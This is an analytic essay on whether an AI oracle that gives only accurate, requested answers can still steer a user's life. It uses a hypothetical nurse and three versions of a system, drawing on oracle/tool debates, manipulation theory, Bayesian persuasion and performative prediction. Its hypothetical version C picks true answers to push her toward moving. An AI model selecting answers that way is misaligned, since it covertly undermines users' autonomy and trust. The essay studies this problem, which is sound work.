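# Whether accurate, requested answers that add up to a changed life count as steering

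## What is the case, and why do people disagree about it?

People now ask AI systems about their own lives, and many act on the answers. When the answers are false or pushy, it is easy to say what went wrong. It is harder to judge a system that gives only accurate answers, and only when asked, but whose user still ends up living a quite different life. Whether the system steered that user depends on what steering is, and there is no agreed account of that.

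Suppose Ana, a hospital nurse, asks an AI system 200 questions over eight months. She asks what nurses earn at each step of the pay scale, what a retraining course costs, what a small flat rents for in another city, how burnout differs from ordinary tiredness, and what legally happens to a house when a couple separates. Every answer is accurate, and the system never mentions her marriage until she does. By the end of the eight months, she has retrained, moved to the other city and divorced.

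Ana's system is an honest oracle. It answers only the questions people ask it, claims no more than its evidence supports, and never raises a topic itself. No system on the market fully meets this standard, but the rest of the case is ordinary. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) classifies about 639,000 conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. In roughly 6% of them, people asked what they should do in their own lives, and three-quarters of those conversations concerned health, work, relationships or money. The 6% excludes requests for objective information, which are the only kind Ana makes, so it leaves out people like her.

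Some evidence suggests that people act on AI advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 2,302 people in Britain, most of whom talked for 20 minutes with OpenAI's GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, about 76% of these reported that they had followed its advice, and the rate was similar for weighty and trivial advice. But about 60% of a control group that had only chatted about hobbies also reported following advice, so part of the 76% may reflect a general readiness to follow, or claim to follow, any suggestion. The researchers had also told GPT-4o to give advice, whereas Ana's system gives none.

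### Three versions of one transcript

Ana sees only the transcript, not what produced it. Three systems could each have given her the same 200 answers, word for word.

- Version A: the evidence alone fixes the answers. The effect that an answer might have on Ana, or on anyone else, plays no part in which answer comes out.
- Version B: the developer trained the system on users' ratings. Past users marked answers as good or bad, and training strengthened whatever had produced the well-rated ones.
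- Version C: the system picks, among accurate answers, those that bring the move nearer. If two true figures for rent would both answer her question, she gets the one that makes the other city look affordable.

It would be a remarkable coincidence if three such systems agreed 200 times in a row. Stipulating that they do holds fixed everything Ana reads, so anyone who judges the versions differently has to base that judgment on something other than the words. The versions differ in what they would have told her in other circumstances. If rents in the other city had been higher, version A would have reported higher rents, whatever the effect on Ana's plans. If past users had preferred a gloomier (but still accurate) account of burnout, version B would have leaned towards a gloomier account. If some other true answer had done more to get Ana to move, version C would have given her that answer.

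Versions A and B both have counterparts in current research. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a system whose outputs depend only on its data, its starting assumptions and the kind of model it is. They call it disinterested because it has no stake in the effects of its predictions. They contrast it with systems trained on human feedback, where an output's reward depends on its effect on the person judging it. They argue that such training selects for outputs that implicitly steer the world.

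*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides data on how far people's ratings diverge from their longer-term interests. It reports severe potential for disempowerment in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million Claude conversations, with much higher rates where people talked about relationships and lifestyle. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more of this potential. The patterns behind this include flattery, verdicts on third parties, and complete scripts for personal messages that users apparently sent as written. None of these appears in Ana's transcript. The study is therefore decent evidence that people can give high ratings to conversations that don't serve their longer-term interests, but weak evidence about what happens when every answer is accurate.

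### Oracles, tools and agents

*Thinking inside the box*, a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, defines an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. The definition leaves open how the system works inside. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 15*, Bostrom explains in his later book *Superintelligence* that an oracle could be a tool with nothing agent-like about it or a rational agent that can act only by answering. A pocket calculator is an oracle too, for a very narrow range of questions.

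"Agent" has two meanings in this literature, and whether Ana's system counts as one depends on which is used. Steven Byrnes, in the blog post *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research*, distinguishes oracles from agents by their output. A voice assistant that reports the weather is an oracle, and one that will also phone the hospital on request is an agent. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, focus on goals. They describe agents as observing their environment and acting in it to achieve something. On this account, agency comes in degrees and increases with a system's goal-directedness, intelligence and affordances, meaning the range of actions open to it. Someone with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be brilliant but have no affordances.

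None of Ana's three systems is an agent by Byrnes's test, because they only put text on a screen. By the test of goals, version C is an agent with narrow affordances. It is goal-directed, meaning that it produces its answers because of where they will lead.

Holden Karnofsky brought the idea of a tool into the debate in 2012, when he was co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. He criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group worried about powerful AI, for assuming that any such AI would have to be an agent. His counterexample, which *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces in full, was Google Maps. The program scores several routes on things like distance and traffic, then displays the best one. The user can follow the route, change the settings to get another, or ignore it. Google Maps generates information for people "to consider, use and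 export or discard", and it has no reason to trick anybody.

Karnofsky described agents and tools as two sets of instructions that begin by calculating, from the available data, which action would most increase some quantity, such as a score for a route's speed. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool summarises the calculation for the user, including the top action, its probable effects and the alternatives that also scored well. Karnofsky thought that programmers could nearly always separate the calculating from the acting, since most existing software already works that way, and that a very capable AI would be far safer as a tool than as an agent. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute answered him in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, where he preferred to call such a system a planning oracle.

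Karnofsky also noted that one could fit a "utility function", a single quantity that a system behaves as if it were maximising, to any set of actions, including those of Google Maps, even though no such quantity drives the program. The same holds for Ana's 200 answers when they are read backwards from the divorce. Someone who knows the outcome can easily find a direction in the answers, but finding one is no evidence that anything was aiming at that outcome.

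Karnofsky's description fits version A well, although Google Maps recommends a route and Ana's oracle recommends nothing. Version C is more awkward for him. It also displays information that Ana may use or discard, so to her it looks like a tool. But it calculates which true sentence to display in order to raise the chance that she moves. Displaying the sentence both summarises the result and carries out the action, so the separation Karnofsky relied on gives no protection. He could fairly reply that nobody who had seen version C's instructions would call it a tool, but Ana has not seen them.

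### Influence, steering, control and manipulation

Influence, the least demanding of these notions, covers any difference that the answers make to what Ana believes, wants or does. Even influence is hard to establish for a real person, because it depends on what that person would have done without the answers. Anthropic concedes that it cannot tell from its transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead. It is part of Ana's story that she would have stayed where she was without the oracle, so the answers did influence her.

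Steering is influence that amounts to directing where someone's life goes. A train timetable influences thousands of journeys every day, but few people would say it directs anyone. So steering requires something more than influence, and people disagree about what that is.

Control requires more than steering does. Someone who controls an outcome can bring it about and maintain it even when the other person resists. None of the three systems controls Ana, because she could close the program at any time, and Version C could do nothing more once she did. A friend who talks someone into emigrating has not controlled them either. That Ana was free to ignore the system fully answers the charge of control, but only partly answers the charge of steering.

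Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgment instead of informing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) distinguishes it from both coercion and rational persuasion. The entry warns that choosing which information to present might be manipulative even when all of it is true, although accurate information would seem to count as persuasion. Its mild example is nutrition labels, which may encourage people to choose food for health over taste.

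Theorists disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence that the person could not easily become aware of. One clear objection, noted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that people call nagging and guilt trips manipulative even though they are hard to miss. For AI systems, *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) proposes four dimensions: whether the system has an incentive to change people, whether it has intent, whether the influence is covert, and whether it does harm. Version C clearly shows the first three. Version B may have an incentive but nothing that should be called intent, and Version A appears to have neither.

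Someone can steer people without manipulating them. A mountain guide steers walkers along a route openly, with their consent, and without bypassing their judgment. So even if the oracle never manipulated Ana, it may still have steered her.

### Whether it steered her, and whether anyone wronged her

Much of the disagreement about cases like Ana's comes from confusing whether the oracle steered her with whether anybody, such as the developer or whoever set the system's aim, wronged her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a parallel distinction for manipulation, between the "identification question" of which influences count as manipulative and the "evaluation question" of when and why those influences are immoral.

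Whether Ana was steered is a separate question from whether she was wronged. If she had hired a career coach and asked to be pushed, the coach would have steered her without wronging her. If the oracle's operator had sold her questions about separation law to an advertiser, the operator would have wronged her without steering her.

Keeping the questions apart also helps avoid a bad argument. The entry warns against defining manipulation very broadly and then condemning all of it, because doing both would rule out nearly every way people ordinarily affect each other. Similarly, if all influence is steering and all steering is wrong, then giving a worried nurse a true answer about her pay wrongs her. Most people tempted by that conclusion respond by denying that the oracle steered her. They could equally accept that it did but deny that this was wrong.

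On the question of steering itself, four views compete:

- The aim-based view looks at whether anything selected the answers because of where they would take her.
- The consent-based view looks at what Ana agreed to, and at whether agreeing to each answer covers the change as a whole.
- The autonomy-based view looks at whether she still governs her own life by values and reasoning that are her own.
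- The outcome-based view looks at whether the new life is better or worse for her than the old one.

Ana's new life is identical in all three versions, so the outcome-based view must give the same verdict on each. The aim-based view must distinguish version A from version C, and version B is its hard case. The other two views could treat the versions alike or differently. Someone might distinguish them by holding that Ana consented to disinterested answers but not to those in version C, or that her reasoning remains her own only if nobody has secretly arranged the material she reasons from.

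### Why the verdict matters

Several proposals for safer AI, including Karnofsky's tool, assume that a system which only informs people leaves the decisions to them. Byrnes suggested a bright-line rule that the most general AI systems may only put pixels on a screen, and hoped that outside auditors could check it (he has since said the post no longer reflects his thinking). The most developed version is the Scientist AI proposal that Bengio and colleagues set out in 2025. Work on it continues, and *AI Safety* (September 2026) builds on its principle that predictions should not be rewarded for what they cause after release.

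All three of Ana's systems obey the pixel rule. If only version C steered her, the rule targets the wrong thing, and people's protection depends on how developers train a system and what they select it for. If version A also steered her, even a perfectly disinterested system redirects the life of everyone who consults it. Freedom from hidden goals would still be worth having, but its defenders could no longer argue that such a system leaves people in control of their lives merely because it only answers questions.

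## How much choice does an accurate answer leave to the answerer?

Version C can only lean towards the move if some of Ana's questions have more than one accurate answer. If each had exactly one, any three accurate systems would have to give the same 200 answers, and an aim could not affect them. A question's latitude is the range of different answers to it that would all be accurate and responsive. Latitude varies a great deal, even between questions that look equally innocent.

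The question "What does this course cost?" leaves the system almost no choice, because the college publishes a fee and any accurate answer has to include it. The system can still choose whether to add the price of textbooks and the wages Ana would lose while studying, which might give her a rather different idea of what she can afford. But she can ask for the fee alone or the total.

"What are my options?" leaves at least five things open:

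- Selection: retraining is an option for a tired nurse, but so are shorter hours, a different ward and six months of unpaid leave.
- Order: something has to come first, and Ana may never read to the end.
- Detail: one option might get a paragraph with figures and another half a line.
- Comparison: the system could set the pay after retraining against what Ana earns now, or against what she would earn in five years if she stayed.
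- Wording: a course that 80% of students finish is also a course that one student in five fails to finish.

Suppose that twelve options are realistic and a readable answer has room for four. Then there are 495 possible selections, each of which the system can put in 24 different orders, which makes 11,880 answers before counting differences in wording. This overstates the latitude that matters, because most of those answers would probably lead to the same outcome for Ana. If she had already made up her mind, all of them would. But version C only needs one answer that works better than what a disinterested system would have said.

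The question "What should I do?" also leaves open how to judge the options. Retraining might be best for Ana's sleep and staying best for her pension, and neither might help her marriage much. A system that recommends one option has weighed these concerns against each other for her. A more careful system could answer conditionally (if sleep matters most to you, then retrain), but it would still have to choose which conditions to mention.

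Ana never asks what she should do, and many of her questions are close to the first kind. The pay scale for nurses, for example, is a table with one correct version. Her question about burnout leaves the answerer far more choice. An accurate answer could focus on the symptoms she has or on the ones she doesn't, and it could mention early or late that rest cures ordinary tiredness.

### Wording, detail and tone

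Wording can matter even when the facts are identical. *Should non-disclosures be considered as morally equivalent to lies*, an article on medical ethics, describes two hypothetical patients who have had the same heart attack and treatment and now have the same symptoms. One doctor tells his patient that he now has "heart failure", and the patient becomes very anxious. The other stresses that the operation succeeded and explains that there is a bit of fluid on the lungs because the heart isn't pumping quite strongly enough. His patient is content and thinks the illness is much less serious.

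Neither doctor said anything false, but according to the article, the first patient got the more accurate picture. This suggests a looser standard of accuracy, which requires every sentence to be true, and a stricter one, which also requires the listener's resulting beliefs to match the facts. The stricter standard leaves the answerer much less choice, and it is much harder to check because a transcript doesn't record what the listener came to believe.

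The two patients are invented, so they don't show how far real readers respond to such differences. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested two features of AI answers, detail and tone, on 304 American adults. A sparse answer had one cited source and one key fact, while a rich answer had at least two of each and at least two statistics. The tone was hedged ("I'm not sure"), neutral or emphatic ("undoubtedly"). Each participant saw all six combinations of detail and tone.

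Each participant did twelve trials on factual claims and twelve on matters of opinion. In each trial, they moved a slider to show how likely they thought a claim was to be true, or how far they agreed with an opinion, then read the AI's answer and moved the slider again. The AI's answers to the factual questions were always correct, although the researchers didn't tell participants so. The experiment is unusually close to Ana's case because the factual trials varied how the AI presented accurate answers.

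Detail and tone both affected how far people moved towards the AI's position. In the researchers' statistical model, extra detail added about 3.7 points on the 100-point scale. Compared with a hedged tone, a neutral tone added about 5.8 points and an emphatic one about 3.4. Detail and a neutral tone also made people more likely to change sides, while an emphatic tone had no clear effect on whether they did. These estimates pool the factual and opinion trials. The shifts were larger for people who started out unsure, which is presumably when someone is most likely to consult an AI system.

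The opinion trials suggest what happens when the answerer has very wide latitude. The researchers prepared answers for and against each opinion, and arranged for the AI to side with participants half the time. Afterwards, participants were on the AI's side 65% of the time. So the choice of which side to argue, which no fact settled, swayed a fair number of people.

This effect shouldn't be overstated. Participants read single answers about other people's claims and didn't have to make any major life changes based on them. In about 19% of all trials, people moved away from the AI's position, partly because some had misread it. Detail is also hard to object to when it helps people believe true things. On the factual questions, moving towards the AI's position made participants more accurate. They were right 63% of the time before reading its answers and 80% afterwards.

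The worry about version C is that it could give some facts more detail than others. It might support its figures on flats in the other city with three sources and a statistic, but cover how often people regret such moves in one sentence. It has less choice about tone, at least if it has to remain an honest oracle. A system that claims no more than its evidence supports can't sound certain about a guess, and systematically hedging things it knows would also be misleading. Wu and colleagues recommend matching expressed confidence to the system's real certainty, which would remove much of the remaining choice about tone. No comparable rule exists for detail, because there is no correct number of statistics to include in support of a fact.

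### True statements that mislead

A speaker can also use the choice of what to say to actively mislead someone with true statements. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) calls this paltering and distinguishes it from lying by commission, where the speaker says something false, and lying by omission, where the speaker passively leaves out something relevant.

*A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* gives the example of someone selling a car that has broken down repeatedly. When a buyer asks whether it has had any mechanical problems in the past year, the seller replies that it drives very smoothly and handles well. This may be true, but it doesn't answer the question. An honest oracle has to answer the question asked, so it couldn't use the crudest palters (true statements meant to mislead), such as this one.

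Accuracy doesn't rule out every misleading answer. Suppose Ana asks what share of people who finish the course have a job six months later, and the system replies that nine in ten do. This is true and answers exactly what she asked. But if most of those people were still in the jobs they had before the course, she has learned almost nothing about her prospects, though she probably thinks she has learned a lot.

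Rogers and colleagues ran two pilot studies and six experiments on paltering, mostly about negotiation. According to Time, these involved more than 1,750 people, and over half of the business executives in one study admitted to paltering. In a 2014 working-paper version, Rogers and colleagues reported that paltering can help negotiators get more of what is at stake, though at some risk to themselves. Francesca Gino is a co-author, and Many Co-Authors' *Living #49* documents where each study's data came from and whether she helped collect them. Anyone who wants to rely on a particular number should check that page first.

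Negotiators have a motive to mislead, so this research bears most directly on version C. But version A might mislead Ana in the same way without any motive. *When intents to educate can misinform* describes "inadvertent paltering", in which a speaker has no wish to deceive and doesn't realise that the message is misleading. If version A has only seen the headline employment figure, it will report nine in ten in good faith, and Ana will draw the same wrong conclusion. But because version A has no motive to favour the move, some of its misleading answers should push her the other way across 200 answers, unless the evidence itself is slanted, as a college's own publicity might well be.

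### Persuading someone who is never misled

Under the stricter standard of accuracy, Ana never ends up with a belief that the evidence doesn't justify. A result in economics shows that a system can meet this standard and still do more than inform her.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) asks whether a sender can change what a perfectly rational receiver does merely by choosing what information to provide. ("Bayesian" means that the receiver revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires.) In the paper's example, a prosecutor wants convictions and a judge wants correct verdicts. The prosecutor chooses which investigation to conduct but must by law report its full outcome, and the judge knows all this. The prosecutor still gets twice as many convictions as there are guilty defendants.

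We can use the same numbers for Ana. Suppose the move succeeds if she qualifies and finds work in the other city. She'll move if she thinks success is at least 50% likely. She starts at 30%, so without new information she'll stay. She asks the system whether the move looks promising for someone like her. The system's goal is to get her to move, and it can choose which assessment to carry out, but it has to report the result truthfully.

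A perfect assessment would come back "promising" exactly when she was going to succeed, so she would move 30% of the time. The system can get her to move more often by picking a less accurate assessment, one that comes back "promising" in every case where she would succeed and in three-sevenths of the cases where she would fail.

Imagine 100 people in Ana's position. Thirty of them would succeed, and all thirty get "promising". Seventy would fail, and three-sevenths of seventy is thirty, so another thirty get "promising" too. That makes sixty "promising" results, of which half are right. Written out with Bayes' rule, her chance of success after that result is

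(0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5.

That is just enough for her to go. The other forty people get "unpromising" and know for certain that they would fail.

The three-sevenths is no accident. A more lenient assessment would produce more "promising" results, but each would be worth less, and once their value falls below 50% nobody moves at all:

| Share of failing cases that get "promising" | "Promising" results per 100 people | Chance of success after "promising" | People who move, per 100 |
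|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100% | 30 |
| 2/7 | 50 | 60% | 50 |
| 3/7 | 60 | 50% | 60 |
| 4/7 | 70 | 43% | 0 |
| All | 100 | 30% | 0 |

Ana never believes anything false. She knows how the assessment works, and she may even know that the system chose it to get her to move. When she concludes that her chances are 50%, she is right. Yet people in her position move twice as often as the move succeeds.

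She also gains nothing from the assessment. Suppose she gets one point for a right decision and none for a wrong one, as the judge does in the paper. If all 100 people ignore the assessment and stay put, 70 of them decide correctly. If they all follow it, the 30 who move and succeed and the 40 who stay decide correctly, which is again 70. A perfect assessment would have scored 100. The system has given her real information but arranged it so that only its own aim benefits.

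This works because probability theory constrains rational beliefs only on average. Her beliefs across all the results she might get must average out to the 30% she started with. Here, her belief rises to 50% in 60% of cases and falls to zero in the other 40%, which averages to 30%. But her decision changes only when her belief reaches 50%. She stays whether her belief is 30% or zero, so the system loses nothing by letting it fall to zero in some cases, and this allows it to raise her belief to 50% in as many others as possible.

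By the same arithmetic, if Ana's threshold is 50%, the system can raise her chance of moving to at most double her starting figure, so someone who began at 10% would move at most 20% of the time. If she insisted on being 90% sure, even the best assessment for the system would move her only a third of the time. Accuracy therefore protects people who start out very doubtful or who demand strong evidence much more than it protects the undecided. If she had started at 55%, the system would have gained nothing by telling her anything, since she was going to move anyway and news could only put her off.

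The model depends on some strong assumptions. Ana and the system have to agree on the initial 30%. She has to know exactly how the assessment works and reason perfectly about it, a condition that Kamenica (2019), a later review, includes in its definition of the field. The system must be unable to hide or distort a result once it has one, and it can't change what she gains or loses by moving. It also controls all her information.

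Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that the ban on hiding results is realistic in some settings, such as drug trials whose design a company has to register in advance. An AI system arguably fits too, because training has largely fixed its rule for turning facts into answers before Ana types anything, but real users don't know what that rule is. They also prove that the sender can't gain more under other rules of communication, so 60% is a ceiling for rational readers, though not for someone who takes "promising" at face value. The assumption that the sender controls what Ana learns, on the other hand, overstates the sender's influence, since she can ring the college or ask her sister, and one good independent source might undo the scheme.

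A system that did this might not still be an honest oracle. If it already had evidence that Ana was one of the seventy who would fail, and told her only that the move looked promising, it would be claiming something its evidence contradicted. A system that chooses what to investigate and then reports everything it finds avoids this problem. Its latitude therefore lies mostly in the choice of what to investigate, which a check on the accuracy of individual answers would never detect.

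Ana can take away the system's choice of what to investigate by asking a narrower question. If she asks how many nurses her age who began this course finished it, and how many of those found new work within a year, the system has only two numbers to report. If a better test were available, nobody would choose for herself one that passes three-sevenths of the people who are going to fail.

This is a good reason to prefer narrow questions for big decisions, but Ana has to know which facts matter to ask them, and people ask broad questions when they don't know that. Her narrow questions may also come from the answer to a broad one. She wouldn't have asked what a flat costs in the other city if an earlier answer had listed four different options.

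### Questions whose answer depends on the answer

With some questions, the system's answer changes the fact it reports, a possibility not considered so far, and more than one answer can be accurate. Suppose Ana asks how likely she is to finish the course. If the system answers 80%, she gives up her hospital shifts and studies properly, which makes her chance 80%. If it answers 20%, she keeps her shifts as insurance and falls behind, which makes her chance 20%.

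This is a self-affecting question, meaning one whose true answer depends on which answer the system gives. Suppose Ana will commit herself if she hears a figure of 50% or more, and hedge if she hears anything lower. Then 60% would be inaccurate, because she would commit herself and her chance would be 80%. An answer of 35% would also be inaccurate, because she would hedge and her chance would be 20%. Only 80% and 20% would be accurate, and the system can't use accuracy to choose between them, even though the choice changes her chance of finishing by 60 percentage points. Asking a narrow question doesn't protect her here, since "How likely am I to finish?" is already about as narrow as a question can be.

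Most of Ana's questions aren't like this; nurses' pay, for example, doesn't change because she hears about it. But predictions about people often affect what they describe. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call such predictions performative. In one of their examples, a bank judges that an applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make itself less likely to come true. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, covers both possibilities and says performativity is less rare than one may think.

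Much of this research is about whole populations, where using a model changes the data it later receives. Ana's case is closer to what *When Predictions Shape Reality (2026)*, following Kim and Perdomo, calls outcome performativity, where a decision changes what happens to a particular person. Sometimes the change is intended. A doctor who predicts that a patient will develop a condition usually hopes to prevent it.

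Write *f*(*q*) for the chance that Ana finishes if the system tells her *q*. An accurate answer is then one for which

*q* = *f*(*q*).

Bengio and colleagues propose a disinterested system whose released predictions should stay the same after it accounts for the effect of releasing them. Mathematicians call such a prediction a fixed point. Bengio and colleagues note that a question may have several fixed points or none. There is none, for example, if Ana relaxes when she hears good news, so that she coasts and has a 20% chance when told 50% or more, but works hard and has an 80% chance when told anything less. Any number she is told will then be wrong. In such cases they suggest choosing the prediction with roughly the smallest error, which for Ana would mean telling her 50% and being 30 points out.

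Training a system for accuracy may not resolve this, as a biased-coin example from Perdomo and colleagues suggests. To use some illustrative numbers, suppose the coin's chance of landing heads is 60% plus one-fifth of the amount by which the predicted chance exceeds 50%. Only a prediction of 62.5% matches the chance of heads it produces. But if the system is scored on its average squared error, including the effect of its predictions on the coin, it does best by predicting about 66.7%, which makes the coin land heads only about 63.3% of the time. That prediction is slightly off, but it makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict.

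A system can reduce its errors by finding out more about the world or by pushing the world towards something easier to predict. In a later overview with the same main title, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call these learning and steering. Steering in this sense doesn't require the system to have any goal for the person concerned. A system that scored itself by its errors might favour telling Ana whichever figure made her future most predictable, whether or not she went on to finish.

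The system could sometimes avoid the choice by giving a forecast for each option instead of a single number. "80% if you give up your shifts, 20% if you keep them" is true whatever Ana then does. This works only when her chances depend on a decision that she can see and make for herself. If hearing a high number improves her chances just by making her more confident, there is no separate decision to mention. Declining to answer isn't neutral either. If her own guess is below 50%, she will keep hedging when the system says nothing, and her chance will be 20%, the same as if the system had told her 20%.

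When the system has to pick one of several accurate numbers, it needs a rule. Researchers at LawZero, the organisation developing the Scientist AI proposal, have suggested two. In the first, from Bengio and colleagues, separate software around the predictor makes the choice using explicit criteria that people have audited. One acceptable criterion is to prefer whichever consistent answer carries the lower predicted risk of a harm the designers have specified. Under a rule like this, somebody still chooses between Ana's two futures, but the basis for the choice is written down, so others can object to it.

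How much this helps her depends on which harms the designers listed. The harms discussed in the paper are mostly things like AI systems escaping human oversight, and a nurse dropping out of a course probably wouldn't count. If the designers did add dropping out to the list, the rule would favour telling Ana 80%, and the system would then be choosing its answer for its consequences. People could inspect the criterion, and many might approve of it, but choosing an answer that way is still what made version C suspicious.

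Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, mention a second kind of rule, which chooses an answer without regard to its consequences. Their system considers various values of *q* and estimates how likely an event would be if each were its answer. They concede that making these estimates accurate is still an open problem. If several answers are consistent, they suggest that the system could, for example, pick the one that commits it to the least about the future.

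They don't say how to measure commitment. The obvious way is to prefer the number closest to 50%, since that is the least definite forecast. On that measure 80% and 20% are tied, and the rule needs a tiebreak. But if the lower figure were 30%, the rule would select it, because it is closer to 50% than 80% is. Ana would then hear 30%, keep her shifts, fall behind and most likely drop out. The rule wasn't designed to produce that result, but she would probably have finished if it had selected the other true answer.

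## Can answers steer if nothing is aiming them?

A bus and a tram can follow the same streets to the same stop, but only the bus driver steers. If she had wanted to go somewhere else, the bus would have turned, but the tram would still have followed its rails. On the aim-based view, Version C likewise steers Ana because it picks whichever true answer brings the move nearer, while Version A doesn't because its answers depend only on the evidence. But someone could reasonably say that rails direct a tram at least as firmly as a driver directs a bus, since they also take people to particular places. Both views have worked-out definitions.

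### Definitions that require an aim

In *Elbow Room* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett says, roughly, that a controller can drive the thing it controls into whichever of that thing's normal states the controller wants. So a controller needs both an aim and the ability to achieve it. Version A has no aim, and version C has the aim but lacks the ability, since Ana can ignore it.

Version C does have feedback, which controllers also rely on. Dennett (2019) points out that everything a remote drone pilot does depends on feedback about what each push of the joystick did. Version C can learn what its answers did from Ana's follow-up questions. If she stops asking about flats after hearing what they cost, it can present the next price differently.

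Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention without the word "wants", which is awkward to use about a program. An agent intends an outcome of its action if a different action, guaranteed to bring about the same outcome, would be just as good for the agent. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He wouldn't light the fire if he were sure to get the money anyway, but he still would if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway. So he intends to get the money but not to destroy the car.

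The same reasoning applies to version C. If Ana's hospital closed and transferred her to the other city, she would move whatever she heard. Version C would then have no reason to prefer the flattering rent figure to any other accurate one, so it normally chooses the flattering one to get her to move.

It is less clear whether version C intended her divorce. If it only foresaw that the move would end her marriage, the divorce is a side effect, like Alice's car. But Ward and colleagues also count the necessary steps in a plan as intended (a robot that fetches coffee also intends to get the beans). If Ana would move only after separating, version C intended the separation too. So even a system with a clear aim may have intended only some of the changes in her life.

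To apply this without looking inside a system, Ward and colleagues guarantee an outcome and see whether the system's behaviour changes. They told GPT-4 to get a user to say "banana". It dropped hints about a long yellow fruit, and kept hinting when the user suggested an apple. When the user suggested a banana, it stopped hinting and agreed. This example is fairly convincing, but another is less so. A user who thought they were having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told them to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it told them to take the aspirin. Ward and colleagues infer that GPT-4 intended the ambulance to be on its way. But perhaps GPT-4 changed its advice only because different advice was appropriate once help was coming.

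The same problem would arise with Ana. If she tells version A that she has signed a lease, it may start including deposits and removal costs in its answers because they now bear on her questions. That wouldn't show that it had ever been trying to get her to sign. Ward and colleagues warn that their behavioural definition may attribute intent to a very broad range of systems. In one of their examples, a naive reading of it implies that GPT-4 intended to teach someone how to make an explosive, because it translated the instructions for a user but refused when the user claimed to know them already.

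### Would different effects have produced different answers?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a related test. It defines agents, roughly, as systems that would behave differently if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit is an agent, because it would charge something else if its customers cared more about price.

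They illustrate the test with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so a quarter of the time the mouse slips and ends up on the opposite side from the one it chose. By choosing right, it gets the cheese 70% of the time:

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

Suppose the ice gets worse and the mouse slips three-quarters of the time. If the mouse learns this and is trying to get the cheese, it will start choosing left, because that is now the better way to end up on the right.

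Suppose Ana takes cheap flats as a sign of a bad neighbourhood, so a low rent figure puts her off. Once version C detects this, it will start giving her the higher of two accurate figures, while version A will give her the same figure as before. The two versions may have produced identical transcripts up to that point, but they respond differently when the effect of an answer changes.

Self-affecting questions complicate this. When Ana asks how likely she is to finish her course, version A has to consider how she would react to each number it might give. If she reacted differently, it would give a different number, so it seems to fail the test despite having no aim. The difference is that an aimed system changes its answers to keep the outcome the same, while version A lets the outcome change. Suppose Ana becomes impossible to encourage and has a 40% chance of finishing whatever she hears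 about her chances. Version A will tell her 40%. A system trying to get her through the course would look for some other true answer that made her more likely to finish.

Version B is harder to classify, because it learned from past users' ratings and then stopped learning. Kenton and colleagues discuss a thermostat that is also fixed once it is made. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will carry on as before, so by itself it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Version B is likewise an agent only together with its training. The finished system won't adapt to a change in how its answers affect people, but its training would have produced a different system if past users had reacted differently.

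Version B's training, though, adapts to how answers affect ratings, which isn't the same as how they affect where people live. If users rate each answer as soon as they've read it, Ana's move is a side effect. But if they rate the system after several months, and people who have moved tend to be pleased with it, training will strengthen whatever gets people to move, even if nobody chose that aim.

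Training on predicted ratings instead of real ones may not help. Kenton and colleagues consider a proposal to reward recommendation systems for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, so that changing the actual user would not increase their reward. But if the developers built that model from data on how past users reacted to recommendations, the system still adapts to how its recommendations change people.

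### Definitions that look at the effect

The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), started from the idea that one person has power over another to the extent that he can get her to do something she wouldn't otherwise do. Who Rules America's *Studying power* quotes this alongside the sociologist Max Weber's older definition of power as people's chance of realising their own will, even against resistance. Dahl's definition mentions only what the other person does, without the will that Weber's requires.

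Ana would have stayed where she was without the oracle, so by Dahl's definition all three versions seem to have had power over her. But by that definition, a train timetable has power over anyone who catches an earlier train because of it. The definition also depends on what a system *can* get someone to do, and version A can't do much, because the evidence and the question determine its answer. It couldn't have got Ana to stay even if it had "preferred" that. I think Dahl's idea describes influence better than it describes steering.

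*Agency as Internal Control* (2024) discusses a dung beetle that finds its way from a dung heap by the polarised light in the sky. According to an account called field theory, the light directs the beetle, and there is no need to attribute intentions or desires to the light. If that is right, something can direct without having an aim. But the light only gives the beetle its bearings, and the beetle does the travelling. This makes version A look rather like a compass, which helps Ana keep to whatever heading she chooses. A compass can do this only if it is accurate, though, and version A's evidence might be slanted.

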